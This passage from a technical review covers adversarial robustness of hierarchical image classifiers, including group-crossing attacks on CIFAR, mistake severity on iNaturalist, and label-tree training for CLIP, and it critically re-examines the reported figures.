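3. Run targeted PGD towards it.
4. Stop if the classifier now returns the target. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the next label on the list.
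5. If no label on the list works, count the picture as having survived.

On CIFAR-100, every picture has 95 labels outside its group. With 20 PGD steps per target, the targeted attack takes 1,900 gradient calculations on a picture if it fails on every target, compared with 20 for an untargeted attack. Ma and colleagues therefore ran the targeted attack on only 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 pictures, but ran the untargeted one on the whole test set.

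The table shows the percentage of pictures labelled correctly at 8/255 with 20 PGD steps. TRADES is a version of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on a clean picture and its attacked copy.

| Test set and training | Fine label, untargeted | Coarse label, untargeted | Coarse label, group-crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0 | 79.7 | 0.0 |
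| CIFAR-10, PGD | 47.7 | 87.4 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.9 | 88.2 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 21.4 | 37.8 | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 26.7 | 41.5 | 30.0 |

The ordinary classifiers' coarse labels had stayed correct only because the untargeted attack wasn't designed to change them. When the attacker tried to change them, none stayed correct, so the 79.7% on CIFAR-10 was not evidence of robustness.

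Adversarial training protects the coarse label, but the accuracy gained by merging fine labels depends on the groups. For the PGD-trained models under the group-crossing attack, coarse accuracy is 24 points higher than fine accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only about 3 points higher on CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that five of the nine possible wrong labels for a CIFAR-10 animal are still in the right group, compared with four of 99 for a CIFAR-100 image.

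The CIFAR-10 results also need a different baseline. A program that answered "animal" to every picture would be right 60% of the time, and no attack could change its answer. The PGD-trained model's 72.0% is only 12 points higher. On CIFAR-100, a program that always named the same group would be right 5% of the time.

Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, found signs of the groups inside adversarially trained networks. They removed the nonlinear parts of each network, which left one vector of pixel weights per label. In the adversarially trained networks, the vectors for two animals pointed in similar directions, while those for an animal and a vehicle pointed in nearly opposite ones. This pattern was much less clear in ordinary networks. Adversarial training seems to make a network rely more on features that members of a group share.

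The last two columns of the table above measure slightly different things. In the untargeted test, the coarse label is wrong whenever the classifier returns a fine label outside the correct group. In the group-crossing test, an attempt succeeds only if the classifier returns the exact target. If the attacker tries to get a cat labeled "truck" and the classifier returns "ship", the attempt counts as a failure, even though the classifier has put a cat in the vehicle group. Counting such attempts as failures can only make a classifier look more robust than it is.

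The 3-point gap between coarse and fine accuracy on CIFAR-100 may be somewhat larger or close to zero, because an accuracy near 25% measured on 1,000 pictures has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way.

The column for a budget of 4/255 in the paper's untargeted CIFAR-100 table is almost certainly a copying error. Its numbers match the 8/255 column except for one digit. It also gives the PGD-trained model a coarse accuracy of 37.8%, lower than the 43.3% under the group-crossing attack at the same budget. The group-crossing attack is designed to change the coarse label, so it should leave fewer pictures correct than the untargeted attack.

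### Defences that only looked better

Ma and colleagues also tried two changes to adversarial training, and both show how an untargeted test can be misleading. In one, they trained a CIFAR-100 network on attacks aimed at random labels outside the true group. Its coarse accuracy was higher than that of a network with ordinary PGD training under the untargeted attack (41.3% against 37.8%), but lower under the group-crossing attack (22.1% against 24.6%).

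In the other, they added a penalty for giving probability to the wrong group, calculated by applying the usual loss to the groups' total probabilities. On CIFAR-10, this raised a small network's coarse accuracy under the standard untargeted attack from 84.1% to 87.4%. Under the group-crossing attack, its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 22.3%, far below the accuracy of always answering "animal".

### A faster attack and a replication

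A year later, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki repeated the comparison with different networks and 19 new attacks in *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (2022). They counted an attack as successful if it produced any label outside the group, which removes the problem with exact targets. At 8/255 with 100 steps, the best of four untargeted attacks left the ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier with 26.5% coarse accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 43.1%. Ma and colleagues' attack lowered these to 0% and 25.4%, close to the original results.

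Kumano and colleagues conclude that standard attacks "cannot cause superclass misclassification" when the groups contain similar-looking things, but their own results contradict this. The ordinary classifier had a coarse accuracy of 87.5% on clean pictures, so an untargeted attack moved most pictures out of their group.

They also ran the test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using 558 groups averaging fewer than two labels each. For the ordinary classifier, coarse accuracy fell from 12.2% under the untargeted attack to 0%. For the adversarially trained one, it fell from 26.1% to 20.6%. The differences are smaller than on CIFAR-100 because, with groups this small, most wrong labels are outside the group anyway.

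On CIFAR-100, trying every outside label took 170 minutes for the adversarially trained model and left its accuracy at 25.4%. When Kumano and colleagues tried the highest-scoring outside labels first, the time fell to 138 minutes with the same accuracy. Trying only the top five took 7 minutes and left accuracy at 25.7%. Trying only the top one took a minute and left it at 28.2%, so the attacker rarely needs a low-scoring target.

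An attacker can also skip the list and lower the whole group at once, but the obvious method, raising the sum of the usual losses for the group's five labels, fails because it can raise the top label's score. Suppose a picture of a tiger gets 0.60 for "tiger", 0.05 for each of the other four large carnivores, and 0.20 for "bus". Each of the five losses pushes its own label's score down by 1 and every label's score up by that label's probability. The net push is 5 × 0.60 − 1 = +2.0 on "tiger" and 5 × 0.20 = +1.0 on "bus", so the attack raises "tiger" faster than "bus".

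In the experiment, the ordinary classifier still had 77.2% coarse accuracy after 100 steps of this attack. Other attacks reduce its coarse accuracy to zero, so someone who tried only this attack would have wrongly thought the coarse label fairly safe.

A better method compares the highest score outside the group with the highest score inside it and tries to reverse their order. This brought the ordinary classifier to 0% and the adversarially trained one to 28.2%. It can waste steps, because lowering the score for "tiger" may raise the score for "lion", which the attack then has to lower too. The best of these faster attacks adds up the scores of all five labels in the group, weighted by their probabilities, and compares the total with the highest score outside. It brought the adversarially trained classifier to 26.3% in about a minute.

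Attacking the group's total probability worked less well on the ordinary classifier, where 6.6% of the coarse labels survived. If the classifier gives the group a total probability of 0.9999, the slopes of this loss are only about a ten-thousandth as steep as for an uncertain picture, so they give the attack little guidance on how to change the image.

Before Ma and colleagues, *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) kept attacks from settling on a similar label by dividing ImageNet's labels into 11 groups and ruling out wrong labels from the true label's group. More recently, *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) added label trees to adversarial training for CLIP.

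### Splitting the network

Ma and colleagues propose a defence that uses one network to predict the group and a separate network for each group to predict the label within it. For CIFAR-100, this means one coarse network and 20 fine ones, each trained on attacked pictures. The system calculates the probability of "cat" by multiplying the coarse network's probability for "animal" by the animal network's probability for "cat".

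Against the 200-step group-crossing attack on CIFAR-100, using the split network instead of the single network raised coarse accuracy from 24.0% to 24.4% with PGD training and from 28.8% to 28.9% with TRADES. Ma and colleagues call the improvement with PGD training significant, but in a test of 1,000 pictures, the two gains amount to four pictures and one picture. Against the 20-step attack, the split network was 1.2 points better than the single network with PGD training but 0.8 points worse with TRADES.

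The split network also had drawbacks. Its 21 parts have a total of about 103 million adjustable weights, four times as many as the single network. With PGD training, its fine accuracy on clean pictures was 48.5%, about ten points lower than the single network's. Its coarse accuracy under the untargeted attack was 30.5%, compared with 37.8% for the single network.

The gains were much larger when there were fewer groups. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, the split network reached 79.5% accuracy under the group-crossing attack, up from 72.0%, with fewer weights than the single network. On a 25-label subset of CIFAR-100 with five groups, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 52.3%. Splitting may help when the groups are few and easy to tell apart, but the CIFAR-100 results give little reason to use it with 20 groups.

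One weakness may be that the system multiplies the coarse and fine probabilities. Suppose the coarse network gives "animal" 0.55 and "vehicle" 0.45 for a picture of a cat. The animal network gives "cat" 0.40, for a final score of 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. The vehicle network, which was trained without animals, gives "truck" 0.90, for a final score of 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.41. The system outputs "truck", although its coarse network gave "animal" the higher probability. An attacker can exploit this by raising the confidence of the network for the wrong group.

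For the adversarially trained systems, the results fit this explanation. When Ma and colleagues attacked only the coarse network of the PGD-trained system, 30.0% of the pictures kept the right group, compared with 24.4% when they attacked the whole system. With ordinary training, 0% kept the right group when they attacked the coarse network and 3.3% when they attacked the whole system. The 3.3% therefore came from another attack that failed on a classifier with no robustness.

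### When the coarse network gives the answer

Some systems use the coarse network's choice to limit the search for a fine label to that group. Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) attacked such a system in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*. Its coarse network sorted photographs from 393 ImageNet labels into eight groups: fish, birds, reptiles, clothes, food, vehicles, electrical devices and dogs. It got 96% of clean photographs right. The researchers didn't train it to resist attacks.

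Their attack uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network to estimate how much each pixel contributed. The attacker then changes the pixels to weaken the evidence for the current group and strengthen the evidence for the runner-up. In a test on 1,000 photographs, this changed the coarse label of 87.1% with a limit of 10/255, 92.5% with 20/255 and 99.3% with 40/255. PGD and DeepFool, two older attacks adapted to the coarse network, each changed the coarse label of every photograph. DeepFool does this by moving the image toward the nearest decision boundary.

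The merging argument doesn't cover this system, because its coarse label comes from a separate network. The coarse label was still harder to change than the fine one. With DeepFool, the overall size of the change averaged 0.45% of the photograph's own when the attack aimed at the coarse label, and 0.20% when it aimed at the fine label. With PGD, the figures were 2.62% and 0.78%. The gap might have been larger if the attacks on the fine label hadn't also had to leave the coarse label unchanged.

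The relevance attack was meant to show which parts of a picture the network depends on. In one photograph of a car with a person inside, the attack shifted the network's evidence from the car to the person, and the coarse label changed from "vehicle" to "clothes".

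## Species photographs: measuring how wrong the wrong label is

A label tree with several levels lets researchers measure how wrong a label is, not just whether it is in the right group. The usual measure, severity, is the height of the lowest common ancestor, the smallest group that contains both the true label and the wrong one. A group's height is the number of steps down to its furthest leaf.

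Suppose a tree puts "cat" and "lynx" in the cat family, the cat family and "dog" among the carnivores, the carnivores among the animals, and the animals and "truck" among things in general. For a photograph of a cat, the severities are:

| Answer | Lowest common ancestor | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 0 |
| lynx | cat family | 1 |
| dog | carnivore | 2 |
| truck | thing | 4 |

These numbers rank the mistakes, but scores of 4 for "truck" and 2 for "dog" don't mean that "truck" is twice as bad. Adding a "living thing" level between "animal" and "thing" would raise the severity of "truck" to 5, although the mistake would be the same. Scores from different trees therefore aren't comparable.

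### An old measure comes back

In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) again measured severity, meaning how wrong a wrong label is, in large-scale image classification. They credit the measure to the papers that introduced ImageNet. The organisers of the ImageNet competition later dropped it because it ranked classifiers in the same order as the plain error rate. They had averaged severity over all pictures, counting correct answers as zero, so the result depended mostly on the number of mistakes.

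Bertinetto and colleagues measured how wrong a classifier's labels were, averaged only over its mistakes. By that measure, well-known ImageNet networks had hardly improved in years, even though their error rates had fallen sharply.

They also used iNaturalist, a collection of volunteers' photographs of wild organisms. Its 1,010 species form an eight-level tree that rises from species at height 0 through genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom to a root at height 7. Labeling a cat as a lynx would score 2, because the two share a family but not a genus, and labeling a cat as a dog would score 3.

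A genus in this tree has 14 species on average, a family 18, an order 30 and a class 112, according to the *Supplemental Material* of a later study by Jeanneret and colleagues. The group sizes imply that a wrong species picked at random would have an average severity of about 5.5. An ordinary network mislabelled 44.0% of the photographs, with an average severity of 2.43, so its mistakes were much closer to the truth than random ones would be.

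### How extra mistakes can improve the score

Averaging severity over mistakes alone can make a worse classifier look better. Suppose a classifier makes 10 mistakes in 100 photographs, with an average severity of 3. A second classifier makes the same 10 mistakes and 10 more, each with a severity of 1. Its average is lower, at (30 + 10)/20 = 2, although it is worse on ten photographs and better on none. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a short general proof that any extra mistakes milder than the current average will lower it. Averaging over all 100 photographs fixes this, because the two classifiers then score 0.30 and 0.40.

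The flaw shows up in real results. One of Bertinetto and colleagues' training methods, soft labels, tells the network that a photograph of a cat is mostly "cat" but also slightly "lynx" and even more slightly "dog". The method of Barz and Denzler arranges the labels in space so that related ones lie close together. These are the iNaturalist results:

| Training | Photographs mislabelled | Severity, mistakes only | Severity, all photographs |
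|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Soft labels, mild | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| Soft labels, strong | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |
| Barz and Denzler | 60.1% | 2.11 | 1.27 |

Mild soft labels give a small but real improvement. The last two methods score best in the third column and worst in the fourth. Karthik and colleagues counted mistakes at each height and found that the strong settings mostly added mild mistakes and left the number of severe ones about the same.

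Some later studies report both averages, which can differ widely. In *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025), CLIP labeled 93.86% of food photographs correctly. Its mistakes had an average severity of 2.45 in a tree of height 4, but the average over all photographs was 0.15.

### Three attacks that use the tree

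Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, measured severity under attack on the same species photographs, which they call iNaturalist-H. Ordinary PGD lowers the probability of the true species relative to all 1,009 others. They kept PGD's small steps but changed which labels compete with the true one:

- The lower hierarchical attack (LHA) aims at near labels, so only species up to a chosen height compete. At height 1, these are the other species in the same genus.
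- The greater hierarchical attack (GHA) aims at far labels, so only species at or above a chosen height compete. At height 1, this includes every other species, which makes it ordinary PGD.
- The node-based hierarchical attack (NHA) aims at a chosen level of the tree. It takes the highest-scoring species in each group at that level and tries to make another group's species beat the true group's. At height 3, it tries to push the label into another order.

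The table shows results for an adversarially trained network at a budget of 4/255, with 50 steps per attack. The third column gives the average severity over all mislabelled photographs. This includes the 68.6% of photographs that the network already got wrong, which Jeanneret and colleagues did not attack. The last column subtracts these to give the approximate severity of the new mistakes.

| Attack | Accuracy | Severity, all mistakes | Severity, new mistakes |
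|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 3.21 | – |
| PGD | 12.3% | 3.20 | 3.2 |
| LHA, height 1 | 14.6% | 2.98 | 2.0 |
| LHA, height 5 | 12.2% | 3.15 | 2.9 |
| GHA, height 6 | 18.4% | 3.33 | 4.0 |
| NHA, height 3 | 16.4% | 3.41 | 4.3 |
| NHA, height 6 | 23.1% | 3.36 | 4.6 |

At the larger heights, LHA lowers accuracy most, but only by about 0.1 points more than PGD. At height 5, the attack can push an image toward any species in the same phylum, so it is hardly restricted to near labels. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that LHA may have this slight advantage because PGD also uses gradients from very distant species, which don't help the attack.

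NHA causes the most severe mistakes but succeeds less often, because it is usually harder to make a classifier choose a label from another kingdom than one from the same genus. Even its mistakes are less severe than random wrong labels, which have an expected severity of 5.5.

Averaging severity over only the mislabelled photographs can hide the harm done by an attack. In the LHA results at height 1, the attack raised the share of mislabelled photographs from 68.6% to 85.4%, but the average severity of the mistakes fell from 3.21 to 2.98. Averaged over all photographs, severity rose from 2.20 to 2.54.

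In the *Supplemental Material*, the researchers combined NHA at height 3 with AutoAttack and also attacked photographs that the classifier had assigned to the wrong species but the right order. This raised the average severity of all mistakes to 4.32, compared with 3.41 in the table. An attacker who wants to cause severe mistakes therefore has a reason to alter photographs that the classifier already gets wrong.

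Kumano and colleagues compared 20 group-crossing attacks. Five try the labels outside the group one at a time, and the other 15 attack the whole group in a single run. The single-run attacks are faster, which matters most when there are a thousand labels, as in ImageNet. On their ImageNet photographs, trying every outside label took about 34 hours. The best single-run attack took 2 minutes, and it left an adversarially trained network's coarse accuracy only about one point higher than trying every label did.

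NHA also needs just one run, but it uses only the highest-scoring label in each group. Kumano and colleagues got slightly better results by using every label in the true group, so doing the same could probably make NHA somewhat more effective.

### Learning kingdoms before species

Jeanneret and colleagues also proposed a defence called Curriculum for Hierarchical Adversarial Training (CHAT), which teaches the network coarse labels before fine ones:

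1. Train on attacked photographs with only the three kingdoms as labels.
2. Move down one level and give each new label the weights of its parent, so that every phylum starts out as a copy of its kingdom.
3. Train the whole network on the new labels, again with attacked photographs.
4. Repeat until the labels are species.

Training moves to the next level after 2%, 4%, 6%, 15%, 25% and 35% of the total training time, which leaves nearly two-thirds for species. Accuracy on clean photographs was 34.1% with this schedule and 26.4% when every level got equal time.

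The paper's abstract reports average gains of 1.85 percentage points in accuracy under attack and 0.17 in severity. Its results section lists accuracy gains of 1.45 points against LHA, 1.72 against GHA and 1.91 against NHA. These average 1.69, so the abstract's accuracy figure may be a little high. The defended networks are still weak. At 4/255, CHAT raised accuracy under PGD from 12.3% to 13.4%.

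The networks in the main comparison also differed in their training settings. In a separate test with equal settings, accuracy under PGD was 11.1% without the curriculum, 11.9% with the curriculum alone, and 12.2% with the curriculum and inherited weights. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the coarse labels first.

CHAT makes the network's mistakes on clean photographs milder but hardly changes how far an attack moves the label, so the improvement in severity has less to do with attacks than the abstract suggests. For the networks trained at 4/255, CHAT lowered the average severity of mistakes on clean photographs from 3.21 to 3.04. If we subtract those mistakes, the ones that PGD added have an average severity of about 3.2 without CHAT and 3.1 with it. At 8/255, the same calculation gives about 3.5 with or without CHAT.

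### Do robust networks make graver mistakes?

Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network made considerably worse mistakes than an ordinary one, even under strong attack. They had expected the opposite, because adversarial training removes the faint patterns that mean nothing to people. They suggest that related labels share some of these patterns, and that the shared patterns help keep mistakes mild.

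Their measure covers only mistakes, though, and the two networks make mistakes on different pictures. In Ma and colleagues' untargeted CIFAR-100 test, for example, the PGD-trained network put more pictures in the right group than the ordinary one did, but a smaller share of its mistakes were within the right group (21%, against about 25%). The robust network probably does worse when only mistakes are counted because it still gets the easier pictures right, so its mistakes are mostly on hard ones.

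Abreu and colleagues' own training method has two stages. For 200 rounds, they altered each picture to push the network's prediction toward one of the five labels most similar to the true one in WordNet, and split the training label equally between those two labels. Then they trained on ordinary pictures for 100 rounds.

The networks were tested on 19 corruptions, including blur. At the lowest strength, the ordinary network's wrong labels were the most closely related to the correct ones for 11 corruptions, and the two-stage network's were for the other eight. At the highest strength, the two-stage network was best by the same measure for nine corruptions, the adversarially trained one for six and the ordinary one for four. The two-stage method may help most when a picture is badly damaged, but this count also ignores how many mistakes each network made.

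### Weighting the change to the image

Severity measures how wrong the label is after an attack. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) instead use the distance between labels to decide which image changes an attacker may make.

They start with a measure called projected displacement, which compares the altered photograph with 50 training pictures from each other label:

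threat = largest value of (distance moved towards a picture) ÷ (half the distance to that picture)

A threat of 1 means that the change has moved the photograph halfway to a picture of something else. This measure suits blur much better than a per-pixel budget. In one example, motion blur changed some values in a photograph of a lionfish by 66% of the full range, but its threat was only 0.43. Replacing the photograph with one from another class changed values by up to 90% and had a threat of 3.30.

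The weighted version multiplies the half-distance by a weight between 0 and 1 that is smaller for similar labels. To get this weight, Muthukumar and colleagues calculate three distances between the labels, based on pixels, appearance and WordNet, and square the smallest.

Suppose a photograph of an English foxhound is 100 units from a picture of an Irish wolfhound and 100 units from a picture of a fire truck. The wolfhound has a weight of 0.25 and the fire truck has a weight of 1. If the threat is capped at 0.4, the attacker can move the photograph at most 5 units towards the wolfhound but 20 towards the fire truck. The test is therefore more lenient about confusing two hounds than about confusing a hound with a truck.

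So far, the weighting has made almost no difference. For each of six robust ImageNet networks, robust accuracy under the weighted and unweighted limits differed by about one point or less. Muthukumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks can't distinguish even distant labels under attack.

The attack may be a better explanation. They ran ordinary AutoAttack and then shrank its changes to fit each limit, so the attack never searched for the most damaging change that the weighted limit allowed. At the same threshold, the unweighted limit allows every change that the weighted one does, so true robust accuracy can't be lower with the weighting. Yet the best network scored 31% with the weighting and 32% without it, so the attack must have missed some damaging changes.

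### When a near label is the dangerous one

Distance in a biological tree follows ancestry, which can be a poor guide to harm. The death cap, a deadly mushroom, belongs to the same genus as the edible Caesar's mushroom. Labelling a death cap "Caesar's mushroom" therefore has a severity of 1, the lowest for any mistake, even though someone could eat it and die. Labelling it "oak" would not lead anyone to eat it, but has the highest severity, 7.

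Severity scores based on WordNet can also fail to match the harm a mistake causes. Bertinetto and colleagues explain why severity matters with the example of a self-driving car, which does more harm by mistaking a person for a tree than by mistaking a lamppost for one. But in WordNet people and trees are both organisms, while a lamppost is an artefact, so mistaking a person for a tree gets the lower severity.

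Kumano and colleagues use a similar example, in which a car mistakes a Persian cat for either a Siamese cat or a sign setting a minimum speed of 120 km/h. They grouped labels by visual similarity but suggest grouping them by danger in future work.

Training a network to respect such groups may be difficult. When Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled the labels in the tree and trained on the shuffled version, mistakes were much more severe, as measured on that tree, than with the real one. Networks seem to learn a group more easily when its members look alike, and dangerous things often look different from one another.

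Another option is to change how the label is chosen without changing the network. Karthik and colleagues revived an old rule that, for each label, multiplies the severity of each possible mistake by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the label with the lowest total. Suppose a network gives "truck" a probability of 0.40, "cat" 0.35 and "lynx" 0.25. Using the severities from the first table, the total for "truck" is 0.60 × 4 = 2.4, while the total for "cat" is 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.85. The rule picks "cat", although "truck" is the most probable label.

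They also prove that penalties taken from a tree never change which label is chosen when one label has a probability above 0.5. A tree gives the same penalty to a mistake in either direction, so it can't represent that eating a death cap is much worse than throwing away a good mushroom.

A classifier can account for the harm a wrong label would cause by choosing the label with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose a network gives a mushroom a 95% probability of being edible and a 5% probability of being a death cap. If the penalty is 1,000 for labeling a death cap edible and 1 for labeling an edible mushroom a death cap, "edible" has an expected penalty of 50 and "death cap" 0.95, so the classifier chooses "death cap". But this rule depends on the network's probabilities, which an attacker can change. If an altered photograph lowers the probability of "death cap" to 0.01%, the expected penalty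 for "edible" falls to 0.1 and the classifier chooses "edible".

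## CLIP attacked through its coarse labels

Unlike the classifiers trained on CIFAR or iNaturalist, OpenAI's CLIP takes its labels as phrases, so a user can add the label "mammal" by typing it. The coarse label then has its own score, which an attacker can target separately.

### A label made of words

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with captions, by predicting which caption went with which picture. To label a new photograph, CLIP works like this:

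1. The user writes a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog".
2. The text encoder computes an embedding for each phrase, and the image encoder computes one for the photograph.
3. CLIP measures the cosine similarity between the photograph and each phrase. This is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. It divides the similarities by a small constant, the temperature, and applies softmax.

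Small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. If "cat" has a similarity of 0.28, "dog" has 0.25 and the temperature is 0.01, the scores are 28 and 25, and "cat" is about 20 times as probable.

Once the embeddings have length 1, each similarity is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image embedding, and the phrase supplies the weights. Adding "mammal" therefore adds a new set of weights, and nothing forces them to agree with the weights for "cat" or "dog". These invented similarities show what can happen to a photograph of a cat:

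| | a cat | a truck | a mammal | a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| After the attack | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

CLIP's fine label is still "cat", with a probability of 98% against "truck", but its coarse label has changed from "mammal" to "vehicle". This can't happen when a system looks up the coarse label from the fine one, so the guarantee from merging labels doesn't cover CLIP's coarse phrases.

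CLIP matches photographs to coarse phrases poorly even without an attack. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, added 820 coarse labels to ImageNet's 1,000 fine ones. For each coarse label, they ranked all the photographs by similarity to the coarse phrase, and again by the highest similarity to any fine phrase under that label. A ranking scores 100 if it puts every true example ahead of every other photograph. The smaller of two CLIP models averaged 24.9 with the coarse phrases and 58.7 with the fine ones. Using the fine phrases improved the ranking for 775 of the 820 labels.

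The captions are the likely cause, because people who post a picture of a leopard tend to write "leopard" rather than "feline". UniCL, a model trained on a labelled collection that includes many coarse classes, scored 38.2 with coarse phrases and 41.2 with fine ones. Adding millions of captioned pictures to its training widened the gap again, to 37.5 with coarse phrases and 65.9 with fine ones. Larger models didn't close the gap.

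*CHiLS* (2023) works around this by comparing the photograph with fine phrases. It multiplies each fine probability by the probability of its coarse phrase, then maps the highest-scoring fine phrase back to its coarse label. The multiplication removes the guarantee, because an attacker can change which fine phrase wins by lowering the probability of the coarse phrase "mammal" alone.

### What robust training buys at 1/255

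Dong, Zhang and colleagues attacked a small version of CLIP through both its fine and coarse labels in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*. Twenty steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255 cut plain CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.1% to 1.5%, and AutoAttack cut it to zero.

The usual defence is to continue CLIP's training on attacked ImageNet photographs. TeCoA keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder to match each attacked photograph to the right phrase. FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels and trains the image encoder to give an attacked photograph nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one. The table compares these with the new method, which uses label trees, and with AoS, a 2025 method from some of the same researchers. The last two columns are averages over ImageNet and 14 other datasets.

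| Further training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 15 datasets, clean | 15 datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 59.1% | 1.5% | 64.9% | 7.2% |
| FARE | 57.9% | 29.8% | 59.7% | 37.9% |
| TeCoA | 58.7% | 41.5% | 52.6% | 38.9% |
| AoS | 60.6% | 47.3% | 61.7% | 43.9% |
| New method, one label tree | 61.2% | 47.8% | 62.1% | 44.3% |
| New method, five label trees | 61.9% | 49.1% | 62.5% | 45.4% |

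The new method beats TeCoA by 6.3 points on attacked ImageNet photographs but beats AoS by only half a point. AoS doesn't use a label tree, so most of the improvement over TeCoA doesn't require one. The new method trains faster than AoS, taking 73 minutes per round instead of 131.

TeCoA may also be an easier baseline to beat than it appears. *Robust CLIP* reports that its retrained TeCoA did much better than the original release, so the size of any gain over TeCoA depends on how carefully TeCoA was trained.

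### Training on every level of the tree

Dong and colleagues start from the observation that earlier methods attack only fine labels during training. They argue that this leaves coarse labels exposed, and that an attack on a coarse label is more general, so it should also do harm at the fine level. Their training works as follows:

1. For each fine label, look up the path to the top of the tree and write a phrase for every level, for example "wolf", "canine", "carnivore" and "mammal".
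2. Move the embeddings of phrases and photographs into a curved space, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones near the edge.
3. Average the photographs of wolves in the current batch to get a point for "wolf". Average the points for "wolf" and "dog" to get one for "canine", and so on up the tree.
4. Compute a single change to each photograph that raises the loss at all levels together.
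5. Adjust the network so that each point moves closer to its own phrase and away from the others.

The curved space is a ball in which distances stretch towards the edge. Take two points at the same distance ρ from the centre of a ball of radius 1, in directions at right angles to each other. The distance between them is

arcosh(1 + 4ρ²/(1 − ρ²)²)

which is about 1.7 when ρ is 0.5 and 5.2 when ρ is 0.9. In ordinary space the distances would be 0.7 and 1.3. The edge therefore has room for a thousand fine labels, while a general label near the centre stays fairly close to everything beneath it. The averaging in step 3 fits this arrangement, because the average of several points near the edge lies nearer the centre.

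Step 4 gives the fine level the most weight. The losses for it and the five levels above it have weights of 1, 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, from bottom to top. Dong and colleagues also tried two other attacks within their training scheme. Attacking only the fine level gave an average accuracy of 41.6% under PGD, and computing separate changes for each level gave 42.4% and took twice as long. A single change that attacks all levels at once gave 44.3%, so about half of the 5.4-point gain over TeCoA comes from attacking the levels together. The rest comes from other parts of the method, which also trains one layer of the text encoder and perturbs the phrases slightly.

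The paper proves that the gap between a right and a wrong label can grow without limit near the edge of the ball in the curved embedding space. But a network can turn a tiny change in the picture into a large move in that space, so the proof doesn't guarantee any robustness against image changes.

When the researchers gave 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels a random wrong parent in the tree, accuracy under PGD fell only from 47.8% to 46.4%, still well above TeCoA's 41.5%. The five-tree version combines trees built on different principles, including biological descent, visual similarity and practical use. A tree based on practical use, for example, groups tigers and crocodiles as "wild predators". Using five trees instead of one raised accuracy under PGD by about a point, and using ten instead of five added only 0.1.

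### Larger budgets

A model trained at 1/255 gives little protection against stronger attacks. Training at a larger budget helps, but it costs accuracy on clean pictures. These are the new method's averages over the 15 datasets, with PGD as the attack:

| Test budget | Attacked, trained at 1/255 | Attacked, trained at the test budget | Clean, trained at the test budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 44.3% | 44.3% | 62.1% |
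| 2/255 | 27.2% | 31.6% | 52.3% |
| 3/255 | 16.1% | 24.6% | 44.3% |
| 4/255 | 9.9% | 19.0% | 38.8% |

Six months later, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) introduced TRAG, a method that did considerably better at the larger budgets without a label tree. TRAG limits how far an image embedding drifts from the one the original CLIP gave the clean picture. It penalises drift most in the directions in which the text encoder's output moves when a label's wording changes slightly. At a budget of 2/255, TRAG kept 41.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 23.3% for TeCoA and 0.3% for plain CLIP.

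Cui and colleagues didn't test the label-tree method, but both papers tested TeCoA on the same size of CLIP, with 14 datasets in common and similar attacks. Their TeCoA scores are within about a point of each other at budgets of 2/255 and above, so the two methods can be roughly compared by their gains over TeCoA. Under attack at 1/255, the label-tree method gained 5.1 points and TRAG gained 6.0. At 4/255, the gains were 1.8 and 8.2 points. On clean pictures, they were 1.1 and 17.1 points. The label tree seems less useful than TRAG for protecting fine labels against anything but the smallest changes.

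Another paper, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), argues that fine-tuning on a set of labelled classes differs too much from CLIP's original training, which weakens the image encoder and limits how well robustness carries over to new tasks. It proposes training instead on attacked images with captions. That probably wouldn't improve CLIP's performance with coarse labels, because captions rarely use words like "feline".

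*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on naturally occurring difficult pictures and found that versions of CLIP made robust to small pixel changes did worse than plain CLIP in most cases.

### Are coarse labels poorly protected?

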